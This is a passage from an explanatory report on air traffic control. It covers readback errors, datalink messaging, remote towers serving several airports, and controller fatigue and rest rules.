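In an invented exchange, a controller says "Northern 482, descend and maintain one two thousand", and the pilot answers "Descend and maintain one two thousand, Northern 482". Each part has a purpose:

- The call sign tells one crew to act and every other crew on the frequency to ignore the message.
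- The instruction, "descend and maintain", tells the crew what to change and that they should stay at the new altitude.
- The value is 12,000 feet. The controller says the digits separately because "one two" is harder to mishear than "twelve".
- In the readback, the pilot repeats the instruction and the value, which shows what the crew heard.
- The controller compares the readback with the clearance and corrects any difference, ideally before the aircraft has moved far.

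The words around a number matter because "two five zero" on its own could be a heading, a speed or an altitude. Prinzo and colleagues give the example of a pilot who answers "Down to two five zero", which could mean slowing down or descending.

Pilots often leave words out, and controllers do too. In the same recordings, 67% of pilots' readbacks left something out but had no wrong values, and nearly all of the omissions were of a standard word, such as "point" in a radio frequency. Koenig (1997) describes an FAA analysis of approach control in which 40% of 2,500 message parts from controllers contained at least one communication error, often a missing key word.

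### How often controllers miss a wrong readback

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of recordings from moderate and busy periods at eight US en route centres. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers another 10 hours from June 2016. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) summarises the earlier results in the last two rows of the table.

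| Recordings | Clearances and instructions | Wrong readbacks | Wrong readbacks the controller did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight centres (Cardosi) | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| En route, Kansas City (Lennertz and colleagues) | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |
| Towers (Chen and colleagues) | Not given | 1% or less | 40% |
| Approach control (Chen and colleagues) | Not given | 6% | 92% |

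The two en route studies together found five uncorrected errors in 57 hours, or about one every 11 hours. There were too few errors to tell whether Kansas City's controllers really missed a larger share.

Chen and colleagues note that a difference in method may explain why the approach control figures look alarming. The approach study counted dropped words and digits as errors, which controllers have little reason to correct when the meaning is clear. Prinzo and colleagues counted omissions separately and still found wrong or swapped values in 4.0% of en route readbacks, about five times Cardosi's rate. The reported error rate therefore depends heavily on how strictly researchers count.

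Controllers disagree about how strict to be about readbacks. Chen and colleagues describe a ground controller at JFK who told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway. The pilot read back the taxiway but not the turn, and the controller let it pass, possibly because turning right was the only sensible way to get there. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* argues against such assumptions. The controller who wrote it has seen airliners turn off their departure routes directly into other traffic.

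In one potentially serious error in Cardosi's recordings, a controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet and didn't notice that the pilot read back 2,000. In another, a controller assigned a speed of 200 knots, and the pilot read back 300 knots and a wrong air pressure setting. The controller corrected the pressure, which came last, but missed the speed. Cardosi points out that people tend to hear what they expect, and that a busy controller may already be thinking about the next clearance.

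Call signs are an even weaker check. In 29 cases, the pilot and the controller used different call signs for the same aircraft, and nobody corrected the difference in 62% of them. In one case, a pilot called in with the wrong flight number and then tried to correct it. The controller missed the correction, and the two used different numbers until the aircraft left the frequency.

### Short messages or fewer messages?

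Longer clearances produce more errors. Cardosi found an error rate of 0.4% for clearances with one piece of information, 0.7% for three and 1.4% for four. Those with five or more made up about 4% of clearances but 26% of errors. Cardosi therefore advises controllers to put no more than four pieces of information in an unexpected message. Prinzo and colleagues recommend limiting a message to three topics, such as altitude, speed and heading, and sending any route clearance separately.

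However, splitting a message does not always help. Cardosi's figures imply an error rate of about 0.65% for two pieces of information, so two messages of two pieces would produce nearly as many errors as one message of four, and would take an extra exchange. But splitting six pieces into two messages of three would cut the error rate from roughly 4% to 1.4%. These rates are rough because the whole study found only 27 errors.

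Missing replies are more common than wrong ones. In Kansas City, controllers had to repeat 5.5% of their messages containing clearances or instructions because the pilot did not answer promptly. Most of the repeated messages were frequency changes.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that one in every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission. The estimate assumes that about 500 US towers each produce two readback errors an hour, day and night. Many towers are quiet or closed overnight, so the true number of errors is probably lower and the risk from each one higher, though most uncorrected errors still do no harm.

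### An accurate readback at Tenerife

A crew and a controller can have different plans even after an accurate readback. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was waiting at the end of the runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. A Pan Am 747 was taxiing along the same runway, and the crews and the controller could not see one another because of low cloud.

The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance that included the word "takeoff". The clearance told them where to fly after takeoff but did not permit them to take off. The captain started the takeoff while the first officer was reading the route back. The first officer read it back correctly and ended with "we are now at takeoff". The controller seems to have thought this meant the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "OK", then told the crew to stand by just as the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway.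 The overlapping calls produced a loud noise in the KLM cockpit. The two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

The pilot read back the route correctly, so checking the readback against the clearance would not have revealed the danger. The misunderstanding came from a phrase that had no standard meaning. Aviation authorities have since reserved "takeoff" for giving or cancelling permission to take off, and controllers use "departure" in other messages.

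### When silence means that all is well

Standard procedures save more talking than standard phrases, because they remove whole messages. A controller can clear a crew "as filed" if the route in the flight plan is acceptable. If the route is neither filed nor published, the controller has to read it out. The most complex message that Prinzo and colleagues recorded was a clearance of more than 70 words, much of it latitudes and longitudes for an ocean crossing.

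Standard cruising levels reduce the need for controllers and pilots to discuss altitude. In most airspace, eastbound aircraft cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, so aircraft flying in opposite directions are normally 1,000 feet apart without a controller's intervention.

Agreements between sectors also reduce the calls needed for coordination. For example, an agreement might require every arrival for a certain airport to cross the sector boundary at 24,000 feet over a named point. The receiving controller can plan on this without asking, and the sending controller needs to call only about an aircraft that won't comply. If there are 20 arrivals an hour and each would otherwise need a 10-second call, the agreement saves each controller more than 3 minutes an hour.

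With these procedures, a controller can take a crew's silence to mean that the flight is following its plan, as long as the radar shows the same. But a crew may also be silent because they are on the wrong frequency. Lennertz and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,315 reports of lost contact in US en route airspace, in which controllers could not reach an airliner for 16 minutes on average.

In an earlier review of reports from Kansas City, 22% of the losses of radio contact happened because the controller never gave the crew the new frequency, and 14% because the controller gave the wrong one. The aircraft usually remains predictable, since rules for radio failure tell crews which route and altitude to fly. But the controller can't move it out of another aircraft's way and has to move the other aircraft instead.

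### How datalink works

In the main form of datalink, CPDLC (controller-pilot data link communications), the controller chooses a text message from a fixed set and fills in the values. The text appears on a screen in one aircraft's cockpit. If the message changes the route, the crew can often load the new route into the flight computer by pressing a button.

L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), from the FAA's datalink contractor, reminds crews that every message needs a response. The usual replies are:

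- WILCO or ACCEPT, if the crew will comply
- UNABLE or REJECT, if they cannot
- STANDBY, if they need more time, after which they must still accept or reject the clearance
- ROGER, to acknowledge an advisory

Crews can also send requests, such as asking to fly up to a certain number of miles left or right of the route to avoid a storm. The controller's clearance gives the permitted distance and the point to return to, and the controller asks the crew to report once the aircraft is back on its route.

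If a pilot mishears a spoken "one two thousand" as "two thousand", the readback will probably reveal the mistake. Text is harder to misunderstand and the crew can reread it, so such mistakes should be rarer with datalink. But a pilot who misreads an altitude can reply WILCO, which does not repeat the value, and the controller then learns of the mistake only when the aircraft goes to the wrong level.

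Controllers give urgent instructions by voice because they can't count on a fast reply to a text message. L3Harris asks crews to review and carry out a clearance, then reply as soon as they safely can. ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from the US airline pilots' union, advises a crew distracted by a message to answer STANDBY or ask for the clearance by voice. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots began answering a spoken frequency change an average of 8 seconds after the controller started speaking. In that time, two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would get more than 2 miles closer to each other.

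### Where crews can use datalink

The FAA's *NAC Data Comm* (2024), a progress report to an industry committee, lists datalink at 65 airports, where crews use it mainly for departure clearances, and at 19 en route centres, two of which were using it only part of the time. In October 2024, 41% of airline flights in en route airspace used datalink. The FAA's *NextGen Final Report* (2025) counts more than 11,000 aircraft equipped to use the airport service.

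Datalink coverage is still incomplete. In June 2026, L3Harris reported that the New York and Washington en route centres had temporarily stopped sending messages and accepting route requests by datalink. The FAA does not guarantee general coverage below 16,000 feet and has no plans to provide datalink at approach facilities. Approach controllers, who give many of the headings, speeds and altitudes, will therefore continue to rely on voice.

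EU law has required most airliners flying above 28,500 feet to carry datalink since February 2020, with exemptions for some older aircraft. This requirement does not show how often controllers use datalink. In the United States, airlines can choose whether to install it. According to the FAA, members of its industry advisory committee were still asking in October 2023 for agreed figures on the benefits to help airlines decide.

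### How much radio time datalink saves

Much of what controllers say is routine enough for text. In 61% of controllers' transmissions in the Kansas City recordings, the controller was either giving a crew a new frequency or answering a crew's first call after switching frequency. Over the 10 hours, controllers and pilots spent 70 minutes on frequency changes, measured from the start of the instruction to the start of the reply, and 51 minutes on first calls, which together took about 20% of the time.

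Datalink could remove nearly all of this if every crew could change frequency by text and listen silently to the new controller. Controllers in parts of New Zealand, Australia and Canada have used silent transfers successfully for years. Some people fear that silent transfers would cause more lost contact, because nobody would notice a crew on the wrong frequency.

According to L3Harris, controllers will use the FAA's planned message for silent frequency changes only when a crew stays with the same controller. Crews entering a new sector will still have to call in. In a sector like those in the recordings, datalink would save about 3 minutes of every hour on frequency changes if 41% of flights used it. Silent transfers between sectors would raise the saving to 5 minutes.

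The FAA estimates that datalink had saved 7.2 million minutes of radio time on 9.1 million en route flights by December 2024. That is about 48 seconds per flight, or six frequency changes at Kansas City's average of 8 seconds each, which is plausible for a flight that crosses several sectors.

The agency's estimate of 1.8 million readback errors prevented is harder to interpret. It works out to one prevented error for every five flights. At the 0.8% error rate in Kansas City, each flight would need about 26 datalink clearances to prevent that many. At the 4.0% rate that Prinzo and colleagues found, five would be enough. The agency therefore probably used a strict definition of error, and most of the errors would have been harmless or corrected by the controller.

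### Does less talking raise capacity?

The Kansas City data show how much radio talk datalink could replace, but they predate en route datalink there. Lennertz and colleagues planned to repeat the measurements about a year after the service started. Comparing radio time before and after would not show how hard the controllers were working unless researchers also collected workload ratings.

In Lee and Prevot's simulation, described earlier, wider use of datalink was associated with lower workload ratings and about 12% more aircraft. However, supervisors rerouted traffic, so the increase is not a clean measure of capacity.

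The gain from datalink is likely to be smaller when only some aircraft use it. In the invented example from the capacity calculation, one controller can handle 29 flights an hour, with 60 seconds of routine work on each plus time for conflicts. Suppose datalink saves 10 seconds of routine work on each flight that uses it.

| Share of flights using datalink | Average routine work per flight | Flights per hour |
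|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 29 |
| 41% | 55.9 seconds | 30 |
| All | 50 seconds | 31 |

Cutting routine work by a sixth raises capacity by only 7%, because the controller still has to find and resolve the same conflicts. The gain would be larger in a sector where radio congestion is the main limit on capacity.

### What pilots no longer overhear

On a shared frequency, pilots hear what the controller tells everyone else. A crew can learn of rough air ahead, or notice that another aircraft has permission to use the same runway. When a datalink message replaces a spoken one, other crews no longer hear it, much as the crews at Washington couldn't hear each other because they were on separate frequencies.

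Answering pilots by text could create extra work. A quarter of the pilots' requests in the Kansas City recordings were about the weather or how smooth the flight would be. Other crews hear a controller's spoken answer and may not need to ask, but if the answer goes by text to one aircraft, the next crew may have to send the same question.

Private messages also prevent a crew from accepting a clearance meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign, unless the controller sends it to the wrong aircraft. Keeping frequently shared information on voice and sending individual route changes by text would preserve some of the benefits of each.

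### New ways to misunderstand

Datalink moves some of the crew's attention from the radio to a screen, and the screen can mislead them. Some flight computers choose the wrong waypoint when two have the same name, so the crew may accept a correct clearance but load the wrong route. Some messages that change an arrival route show a load button that does not load the arrival, so the pilots have to enter it by hand. L3Harris tells crews to check the loaded route and use voice if anything is unclear.

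Pilots can also mistake a missing reply to a text request for permission. On some Airbus aircraft, if a request has gone unanswered for seven and a half minutes, the display alternates between "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY". L3Harris reports that pilots have mistaken this for a clearance and changed course or altitude. A pilot who hears no answer to a spoken request is less likely to think the controller has approved it.

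Messages can arrive after the traffic has changed. In October 2017, the US business aviation association reported that the Iridium satellite network had delivered altitude clearances several hours late (NBAA, 2017). The network retried delivery of a message for up to 24 hours. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators, one aircraft climbed 1,000 feet in response to a clearance meant for its previous flight. Several air traffic services banned datalink over Iridium until tests showed that the network had stopped queuing messages this way.

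Late messages have affected US domestic flights too. Aviation Today (2019) reports that the FAA temporarily turned off en route datalink after finding two faults that delayed messages. The agency fixed both and said controllers' equipment would alert them if messages were delayed again. Such an alert lets the controller intervene, but it also gives them something else to monitor.

### When fewer spoken words mean less work

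Datalink reduces workload when a routine message reaches the crew, they answer promptly and the controller needs to do nothing more. With a frequency change, for example, the controller no longer has to wait for a gap on the radio, listen to a readback or repeat the frequency to a crew who missed it.

The saving disappears if the message fails. L3Harris attributes about a quarter of datalink problems to crews who do not respond to certain messages, forcing controllers back to voice. The controller has to notice the missing reply, call the crew and make sure they don't act on both the text and the radio call. While waiting, the controller must remember which aircraft have answered by text and which by radio.

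Bad weather could reduce the benefit of text messages when controllers most need it. Radio channels in Kansas City were in use 35% of the time on average, but 64% in the busiest hour. The busiest periods involved heavy or complex traffic, storms or turbulence. Crews are also likely to have urgent requests in these conditions, and L3Harris tells them to make those by voice. Crews who have already left their route to avoid a storm must also use voice if they need to deviate again.

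A quiet frequency can also mean that controllers and pilots are skipping parts of the procedure. Lennertz and colleagues warn that when a frequency is nearly full, controllers speak faster and pilots have less opportunity to read back clearances. Dropping readbacks reduces the number of words but leaves the controller with less evidence that crews have understood.

Supervisors who judge workload partly by how busy the radio sounds will need other information as more communication moves to text. A controller may be silent because the traffic is easy, or because they are writing messages, waiting for replies and working out how to separate several aircraft. Counting text messages alongside radio calls would measure communication better, but it would still leave out the work of planning how to separate aircraft.

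## One controller serving several airports from a remote tower

A small airport may have no flights for long stretches, but someone still has to be on duty. A remote tower lets that person work in another building, often in another town, and watch the airport on screens. This changes how much one person supervises only if they also take on a second or third airport at the same time.

### How a remote tower works

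Cameras at the airport send live video to a control room, where a row of screens shows it as one wide view. A camera that turns and zooms replaces the controller's binoculars. *Utvikling av senter for fjernstyrte tårn for lufttrafikktjenester* (Duestad, 2025) describes the equipment used by the remote tower centre in Bodø, northern Norway. The equipment includes infrared cameras, a laser range finder, a signal lamp and weather sensors, and is connected to the centre by a network with built-in backups. The controller talks to pilots by radio, as in an ordinary tower.

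The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome traffic services* (2023) advises services to test the video picture against the controller's tasks rather than try to match human eyesight. For example, a controller might need to spot an aircraft of a certain size 5 nautical miles out, recognise it in time to clear it to land, and follow it to the parking area. EASA also says that a flat screen does not make distances harder to judge. Two-eyed depth perception works only up to about 6 metres, so a controller at a window already relies on size, movement and landmarks.

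Remote tower software can add visual aids that a window can't provide, such as a label that follows each aircraft. EASA warns air traffic services to plan for losing these aids, because controllers may come to depend on them.

### Three ways to staff the screens

| Form | What one person supervises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One airport | The same as in an ordinary tower | Örnsköldsvik in Sweden; Bartow and Kenai in the United States |
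| Several airports in turn | Two airports, but never with aircraft moving at both | Bodø centre |
| Several airports at once | Two or three airports, with aircraft moving at more than one | Bodø centre, as a trial in 2026 |

Serving airports in turn saves staff time without requiring anyone to watch traffic at two airports at once. At Bodø, one person serves two airports this way, from two separate workstations. Only the last form in the table increases how much a person has to follow at once.

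### Where each form operates

Sweden opened the first fully remote tower in 2015, for Örnsköldsvik. The FAA followed in November 2026, activating digital towers at Bartow Executive Airport in Florida and Kenai Municipal Airport in Alaska. Five more US airports are due to get them, according to *US FAA launches first digital air traffic control towers* (Corry, 2026).

Norway has gone furthest with simultaneous service. Avinor, a state-owned company, serves 14 airports from its Bodø centre. According to Avinor's *Digital towers*, the Norwegian aviation authority approved a trial with four pairs of airports: Rørvik and Namsos, Mehamn and Hasvik, Vardø and Berlevåg, and Røst and Svolvær. The trial began on 10 February 2026 and was due to run until the end of September. Avinor describes it as a way to gain experience before any wider use, and gives no results.

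The people doing this work in Bodø are flight information officers, not air traffic controllers. They tell pilots about traffic, weather and the runway but can't control aircraft, so the pilots decide what to do with the information. The Norwegian trial can therefore show whether one person can follow two airports, but it is weaker evidence about whether one person can safely issue landing and takeoff clearances at both.

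The airports are also quiet. Most handle 5,000 to 10,000 takeoffs and landings a year, or about 14 to 27 a day, according to *The multiplier effect of SESAR remote towers* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research.

The German and Swedish air traffic services, DFS and LFV, ran exercises in simultaneous service in 2014. EASA wrote in March 2023 that nobody had yet put the idea into operation, and Avinor says in ATC Network's *Avinor starts multiple airport operations trials* that it was the first in the world to do so. If Avinor is right, neither Germany nor Sweden had a simultaneous service in operation before February 2026.

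### EASA sets conditions but no number

EASA's 2023 guidance was still current in January 2026, when the agency republished it in *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026). Under the guidance, a service provider may combine airports only when it is certain that it can manage the workload and complexity, and it must support this with a safety assessment of those particular airports. The guidance does not set a maximum number of airports or flights.

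The guidance permits more than the research behind it covers. EASA considers that trials have validated one person serving two "low-density" airports, where usually only one aircraft is moving and rarely two or more. The trials combined airports with the same kind of service, so EASA makes no recommendation on pairing an airport that has controllers with one that has only flight information. It recommends that service providers first gain experience with one airport per person.

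Controllers also need a separate endorsement for each airport. EASA reports that, in current experience, a controller can safely maintain three endorsements. This figure concerns how many airports a controller can stay competent at, not how many they can watch at once.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking goes further than EASA's two quiet airports. It states that one workstation can handle two airports with 15,000 to 40,000 movements (takeoffs or landings) a year, or three with fewer than 15,000.

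### How often two airports are busy together

Annual totals don't show how often a controller will have aircraft moving at two airports at once. Suppose every airport is open 16 hours a day, movements happen at random times, and each movement needs attention for 10 minutes.

| Movements a year at each airport | Time one airport is busy | Time both of two airports are busy | Time at least two of three airports are busy |
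|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| 15,000 | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| 40,000 | 68% | 46% | Not proposed |

At the traffic levels in Bodø, a pair of airports might have coincidences for 20 minutes to an hour a day. At the top of SESAR's range, they would have them for nearly half the day. Serving two airports is therefore a quite different job at these two traffic levels. Real flights don't arrive at random, and a shared morning peak would make coincidences more common than the table suggests.

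Aircraft at different airports can't collide, so controlling two airports from a remote tower is easier in one respect than controlling a sector. Four aircraft at one airport form six pairs that might conflict, but the same four split evenly between two airports form only two. The extra difficulty comes from keeping track of two unrelated traffic situations and switching between them.

EASA reports that in the trials, the total amount and complexity of traffic generally affected workload more than the number of airports did. Duestad, head of operations at Bodø, tells staff that two airports mean twice as many tasks and three mean three times as many, which he admits is a simplification. Both can be right, because most work comes with the flights, but each airport also has its own weather reports, vehicles and telephone lines that need attention even when nothing is flying.

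### What the trials found

In a 2014 trial, one person in Bodø provided flight information to Røst airport and the heliport on the nearby island of Værøy. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Remote tower for two low-density airports* (2014) calls it a live trial, but another SESAR account calls it a shadow-mode trial. In shadow mode, remote staff usually follow real traffic while someone else remains responsible for it, so a mistake would have no consequences. Both sites also had very little traffic, so the trial tested whether the arrangement could work at all, not how much traffic one person could handle.

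In a more demanding simulation at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig, one controller handled three Hungarian airports with a total of 30 movements an hour. *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025), a paper by the controllers' federation IFATCA, points out that most of this traffic was at Budapest. Debrecen had much less, and Pápa is a military airfield. The controller's task was therefore closer to running one busy airport and two quiet ones than to dividing attention equally among three.

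The organisers called the test a success. One participating controller said the idea still needed a lot of development and research before it would be "really safe, useful and efficient". Another enjoyed the test but thought the idea needed intensive technical development. IFATCA's account gives no workload ratings or count of missed events, so it doesn't show how close the controllers came to their limit.

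Later SESAR work tested having a supervisor move one airport to a colleague when a controller got too busy. According to IFATCA, a human factors specialist reported that workload rose for a few minutes while the controller built up a picture of the traffic. The screen layout also changed when an airport was reassigned, which confused controllers and made them briefly lose situation awareness. Supervisors found it hard to spot peaks and split the airports in time. Apart from the display changes, the same problems occur when a sector is split late.

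Before the Norwegian trial, Avinor and its supplier Indra ran simulations in which one officer handled two or three quiet airports and traffic suddenly picked up at one of them. They concluded that officers must be able to hand an airport over to someone else. They also found that a light aircraft needs closer watching than a scheduled flight under instrument rules. An airport without a parallel taxiway also takes more attention, because aircraft have to taxi along the runway.

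### Keeping movements apart in time

EASA describes several stages at which a service can keep flights at different airports from coinciding. The service can choose which airports to pair by comparing their timetables, and delay a flight at its origin once flight plans show a clash. A controller can then hold one aircraft at the gate, or slow an arrival, while another lands elsewhere. A flight information officer can only tell pilots about a delay or arrange one through another air traffic unit.

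EASA doesn't give a maximum number of simultaneous movements. It leaves each service to assess how likely they are and what effect they would have. Avinor has set criteria for when officers may start and must stop serving two airports at once, and says it evaluates the trial continuously with the aviation authority and the airline Widerøe. ATC Network's report of the launch doesn't give the criteria, so it is unclear whether they include a traffic figure or rely on someone's judgement, as the decision to combine positions at Washington did.

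### Keeping the airports distinct

Duestad lists new risks in Bodø, including an officer giving information to an aircraft at the wrong airport, the wrong crew acting on a message, and the officer mixing up the two airports.

The Bodø screens show the two airports one above the other, normally with the more complex one at the bottom. The smaller displays on the desk follow the same order. Officers should swap the airports only in a quiet period, because they need time to get used to a new scanning pattern. They also keep optional windows closed, since a cluttered screen takes longer to scan. Avinor doesn't yet have enough experience to know which scanning pattern is best.

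EASA recommends marking each airport clearly in the picture, especially at night or when the weather is similar at both. In the SESAR trials, sound from the airports helped controllers notice events, particularly when it came from the direction of the corresponding screen.

Radio frequencies for the different airports can be kept separate or linked, a choice like the one the NTSB raised after the Washington collision. With separate frequencies, pilots may call while the controller is busy with another airport, and the controller may answer on the wrong frequency. With linked frequencies, a pilot approaching runway 27 at one airport might accept a landing clearance meant for runway 27 at another. The SESAR trials supported linking aircraft frequencies and keeping vehicle frequencies separate. EASA advises services to consider adding the airport's name to clearances where runway names could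 be confused, and giving vehicles at each airport a different series of call signs.

### When something goes wrong at one airport

If there is an emergency at one airport, EASA suggests stopping or delaying traffic at the other, calling a qualified colleague to help, or moving airports between workstations so that one workstation is used only for the emergency. Handing over the quiet airport will usually make sense, because the briefing is shorter and the controller who already understands the emergency keeps handling it.

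This works only if a colleague is free and qualified for that airport. Bodø has a supervisor who assigns airports to workstations, and Duestad describes a new support role, called CO, for the simultaneous service. Workstations have a standard layout so that this person can help quickly. The officer who has both airports must still manage them for the first minute or two.

### What the controllers object to

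IFATCA has opposed simultaneous service since 2014. In 2025 its technical committee proposed keeping this position but wording it more mildly, because a flat refusal might exclude the federation from discussions about how to introduce the service. The committee's main complaint is that it could not find the documents to support EASA's claim that there is enough information to guide safe use.

IFATCA's argument about emergencies and handovers is stronger than its arguments from laboratory research and past accidents, because the problems appeared in the developers' own tests. In the laboratory research, people could track only about four moving objects at once, but controllers don't have to follow every aircraft continuously and have labels and flight strips to help them. The accidents it cites, runway collisions at Tenerife and at Tokyo's Haneda airport, show how dangerous losing track of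 a runway can be. But each happened at a single airport, so they don't show that adding a second airport makes it more likely.

Avinor's own list includes most of these risks, but it says that training can increase an officer's capacity, that the equipment and procedures support the officer, and that it aims for the same level of safety as in a traditional tower. Duestad also warns that even an officer serving several airports will have long periods without traffic, and may get bored and stop scanning.

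Controllers also suspect that the purpose is to save money. EASA agrees that cost is often a main reason, especially for simultaneous service, and Avinor expects lower expenses, which it says help to preserve Norway's air routes. IFATCA cites a 2019 report by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, which found that remote towers reach their full savings only if one person serves several airports simultaneously. Bodø's staffing is consistent with that finding. The centre had 18 employees for 4 airports in spring 2022 and 58 for 14 in April 2025, so employees per airport fell only from 4.5 to 4.1.

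SESAR estimates that simultaneous service can reduce the number of controllers needed by up to 25%. Two airports that normally need one controller each would reach that figure if they shared a controller half of the time. They could still return to one controller each whenever they get busy, as long as the second controller is still on shift.

As the Bodø centre grows, its supervisor may no longer always be able to give each airport its own workstation. The centre has 16 workstations for 14 airports, so each airport could have its own now, but SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the centre plans to serve 22. Unless Avinor adds workstations, some airports would have to share whenever all 22 are open, for example with two airports at each of six workstations.

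## Fatigue rules, shift schedules and sustained attention

A traffic limit assumes that the controller is alert. A controller who can safely handle fifteen aircraft at 3 p.m. may struggle with the same number at 4 a.m., or after hours without a break.

Attention drifts during a long spell of monitoring, even in a person who has slept well, and breaks help restore it. Lost sleep adds up from one shift to the next, and a half-hour break can't make up for it, so services set a minimum rest between shifts. The body clock also makes people sleepy in the early hours and makes daytime sleep difficult, so a controller may still arrive tired for a night shift after plenty of time off. Services can limit this by restricting night shifts and how quickly shift times change.

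### The limits in three jurisdictions

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time on position | Normally 2 hours | Each service decides | 2 hours |
| Break | No minimum for rest breaks | Each service decides | 30 minutes |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours | Each service decides | 12 hours, occasionally 11 |
| Night shifts | 12 hours off afterwards | Each service decides | Two in a row, then 54 hours off |
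| Consecutive duties | 24 hours off in every 7 days | Each service decides | Six, then 60 hours off |

The American limits come partly from federal rules and partly from agreements between the FAA and NATCA, the controllers' union. The British limits come from SRATCOH, the Civil Aviation Authority's long-standing scheme for controllers' hours, which allows longer sessions at quiet units.

EU law lists what a roster must cover but gives no numbers for working time or rest, so two European services can both comply while giving their controllers quite different amounts of rest. EASA (2024) attributes the missing numbers to a lack of consensus when the EU drew up the rules in 2015 and 2017.

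### How long attention lasts

In a 1989 simulation, Thackray and Touchstone found that participants detected conflicts more slowly after 90 minutes. The NTSB cited the study after the Washington collision. Three sleep scientists wrote in *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, a 2024 report for the FAA, that controllers need a break after 90 to 120 minutes.

The two-hour American limit is at the top of that range, and it does not cover supervisors, such as the one at Washington. The panel asked the FAA to reassess the limit because one figure may not suit every type of facility and every hour of the day. Steady afternoon traffic makes different demands on attention than very little traffic at 4 a.m.

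### Why a break creates a new risk

At every break, another controller has to take over the traffic. The outgoing controller gives a relief briefing, often while still handling aircraft, in the same four stages as any other transfer of a position. If the outgoing controller plans to turn one of two converging aircraft and forgets to mention it, the replacement has to spot the conflict without warning and has less time to solve it.

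The high share of errors in the first 20 minutes on position, described earlier, could mean that taking over a position is risky or only that sessions are short. If every session lasts an hour, the first 20 minutes make up a third of working time, so a third of errors would happen then even if taking over added no risk. With two-hour sessions, the expected share would be a sixth.

If takeovers add risk, shorter sessions are not always safer. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* puts the average time on position at almost exactly four hours per eight-hour shift. In an invented example, each of those 240 minutes carries one unit of risk, which doubles for 10 minutes after each takeover and rises by half once a session passes 90 minutes.

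| Session length | Takeovers | Extra risk from takeovers | Extra risk from long sessions | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 80 | 0 | 320 |
| 60 minutes | 4 | 40 | 0 | 280 |
| 80 minutes | 3 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| 120 minutes | 2 | 20 | 30 | 290 |
| 240 minutes | 1 | 10 | 75 | 325 |

With these numbers, changing controllers every half-hour is almost as risky as having one work four hours without a break. The best length of time between changes depends on how much risk a takeover adds and how quickly attention falls, but nobody seems to have measured either well in live operations. A supervisor can reduce the risk of a takeover by arranging it during a lull.

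### Sleep on the 2-2-1 schedule

Many American controllers work the 2-2-1, or "the rattler", a pattern of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift. Each type of shift starts earlier in the day than the last, which packs five shifts into less than four full days and leaves a long weekend. The table shows an invented version that complies with the 2026 rules, alongside the average sleep that 95 controllers at Miami's en route centre recorded in a 1995 FAA study.

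| Shift | Hours | Time off beforehand | Sleep beforehand (Miami) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | 15:00–23:00 | 80 hours | About 8 hours |
| Tuesday afternoon | 14:00–22:00 | 15 hours | About 8 hours |
| Wednesday morning | 08:00–16:00 | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday morning | 05:00–13:00 | 13 hours | 5 hours |
| Thursday midnight | 23:00–07:00 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |

The Miami controllers slept a total of about 28 hours before their five shifts, nearly 12 hours less than if they had slept eight hours before each one. They slept least before the shift when the body clock makes it hardest to stay awake.

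Other studies found similar results. In an FAA survey of more than 4,000 controllers in 1999 and 2000, sleep before a midnight shift averaged 3.5 hours. A 2012 NASA study found 3.25 hours. All three studies predate the current rest rules, which allow a little more time between shifts. But the extra time before a midnight shift falls in the afternoon or evening, when many people find it hard to sleep, so two more hours off may add much less than two hours of sleep.

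In the NASA study, 70% of controllers with regular midnight shifts said they had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year. Among all respondents, 18% reported an operational event that year, and 56% of those, or about one in ten of all respondents, thought fatigue had contributed. These are self-reports, and a controller may prefer to blame a mistake on tiredness. The sleep figures are stronger evidence because they agree across three studies, but they don't show how many errors a better schedule would prevent.

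The problem is mostly the schedules that the rules allowed. In the first ten weeks of 2024, controllers worked more than 33,000 midnight shifts that began on the same day as an earlier shift. In 99.6% of cases they had the eight hours off that the FAA intended, so stricter enforcement would have changed very few of these shifts.

### What happened to the 2024 rest rules

The panel urged the FAA to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule and require more time off before shifts. AVweb's *FAA announces revised air traffic controller rest guidelines* reports that the agency's administrator responded in April 2024 by ordering 10 hours off between shifts, up from 9, and 12 hours before a midnight shift. In July, the FAA and the union signed an agreement (NATCA, 2024) that also required 12 hours off after a midnight shift. The rules took effect with the 2025 schedules.

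The requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift lasted one year. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended it for 2026 but kept the other two requirements. In NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025), union president Nick Daniels explained that the rule put too much strain on short-staffed facilities and on controllers' work-life balance.

The suspended rule was the one that conflicted with the 2-2-1 schedule. To give a controller 12 hours off before a midnight shift starting at 23:00, an eight-hour morning shift would have to end by 11:00 and so start by 03:00. The remaining rule is much easier for facilities to meet, because the midnight shift in a 2-2-1 normally comes just before the days off.

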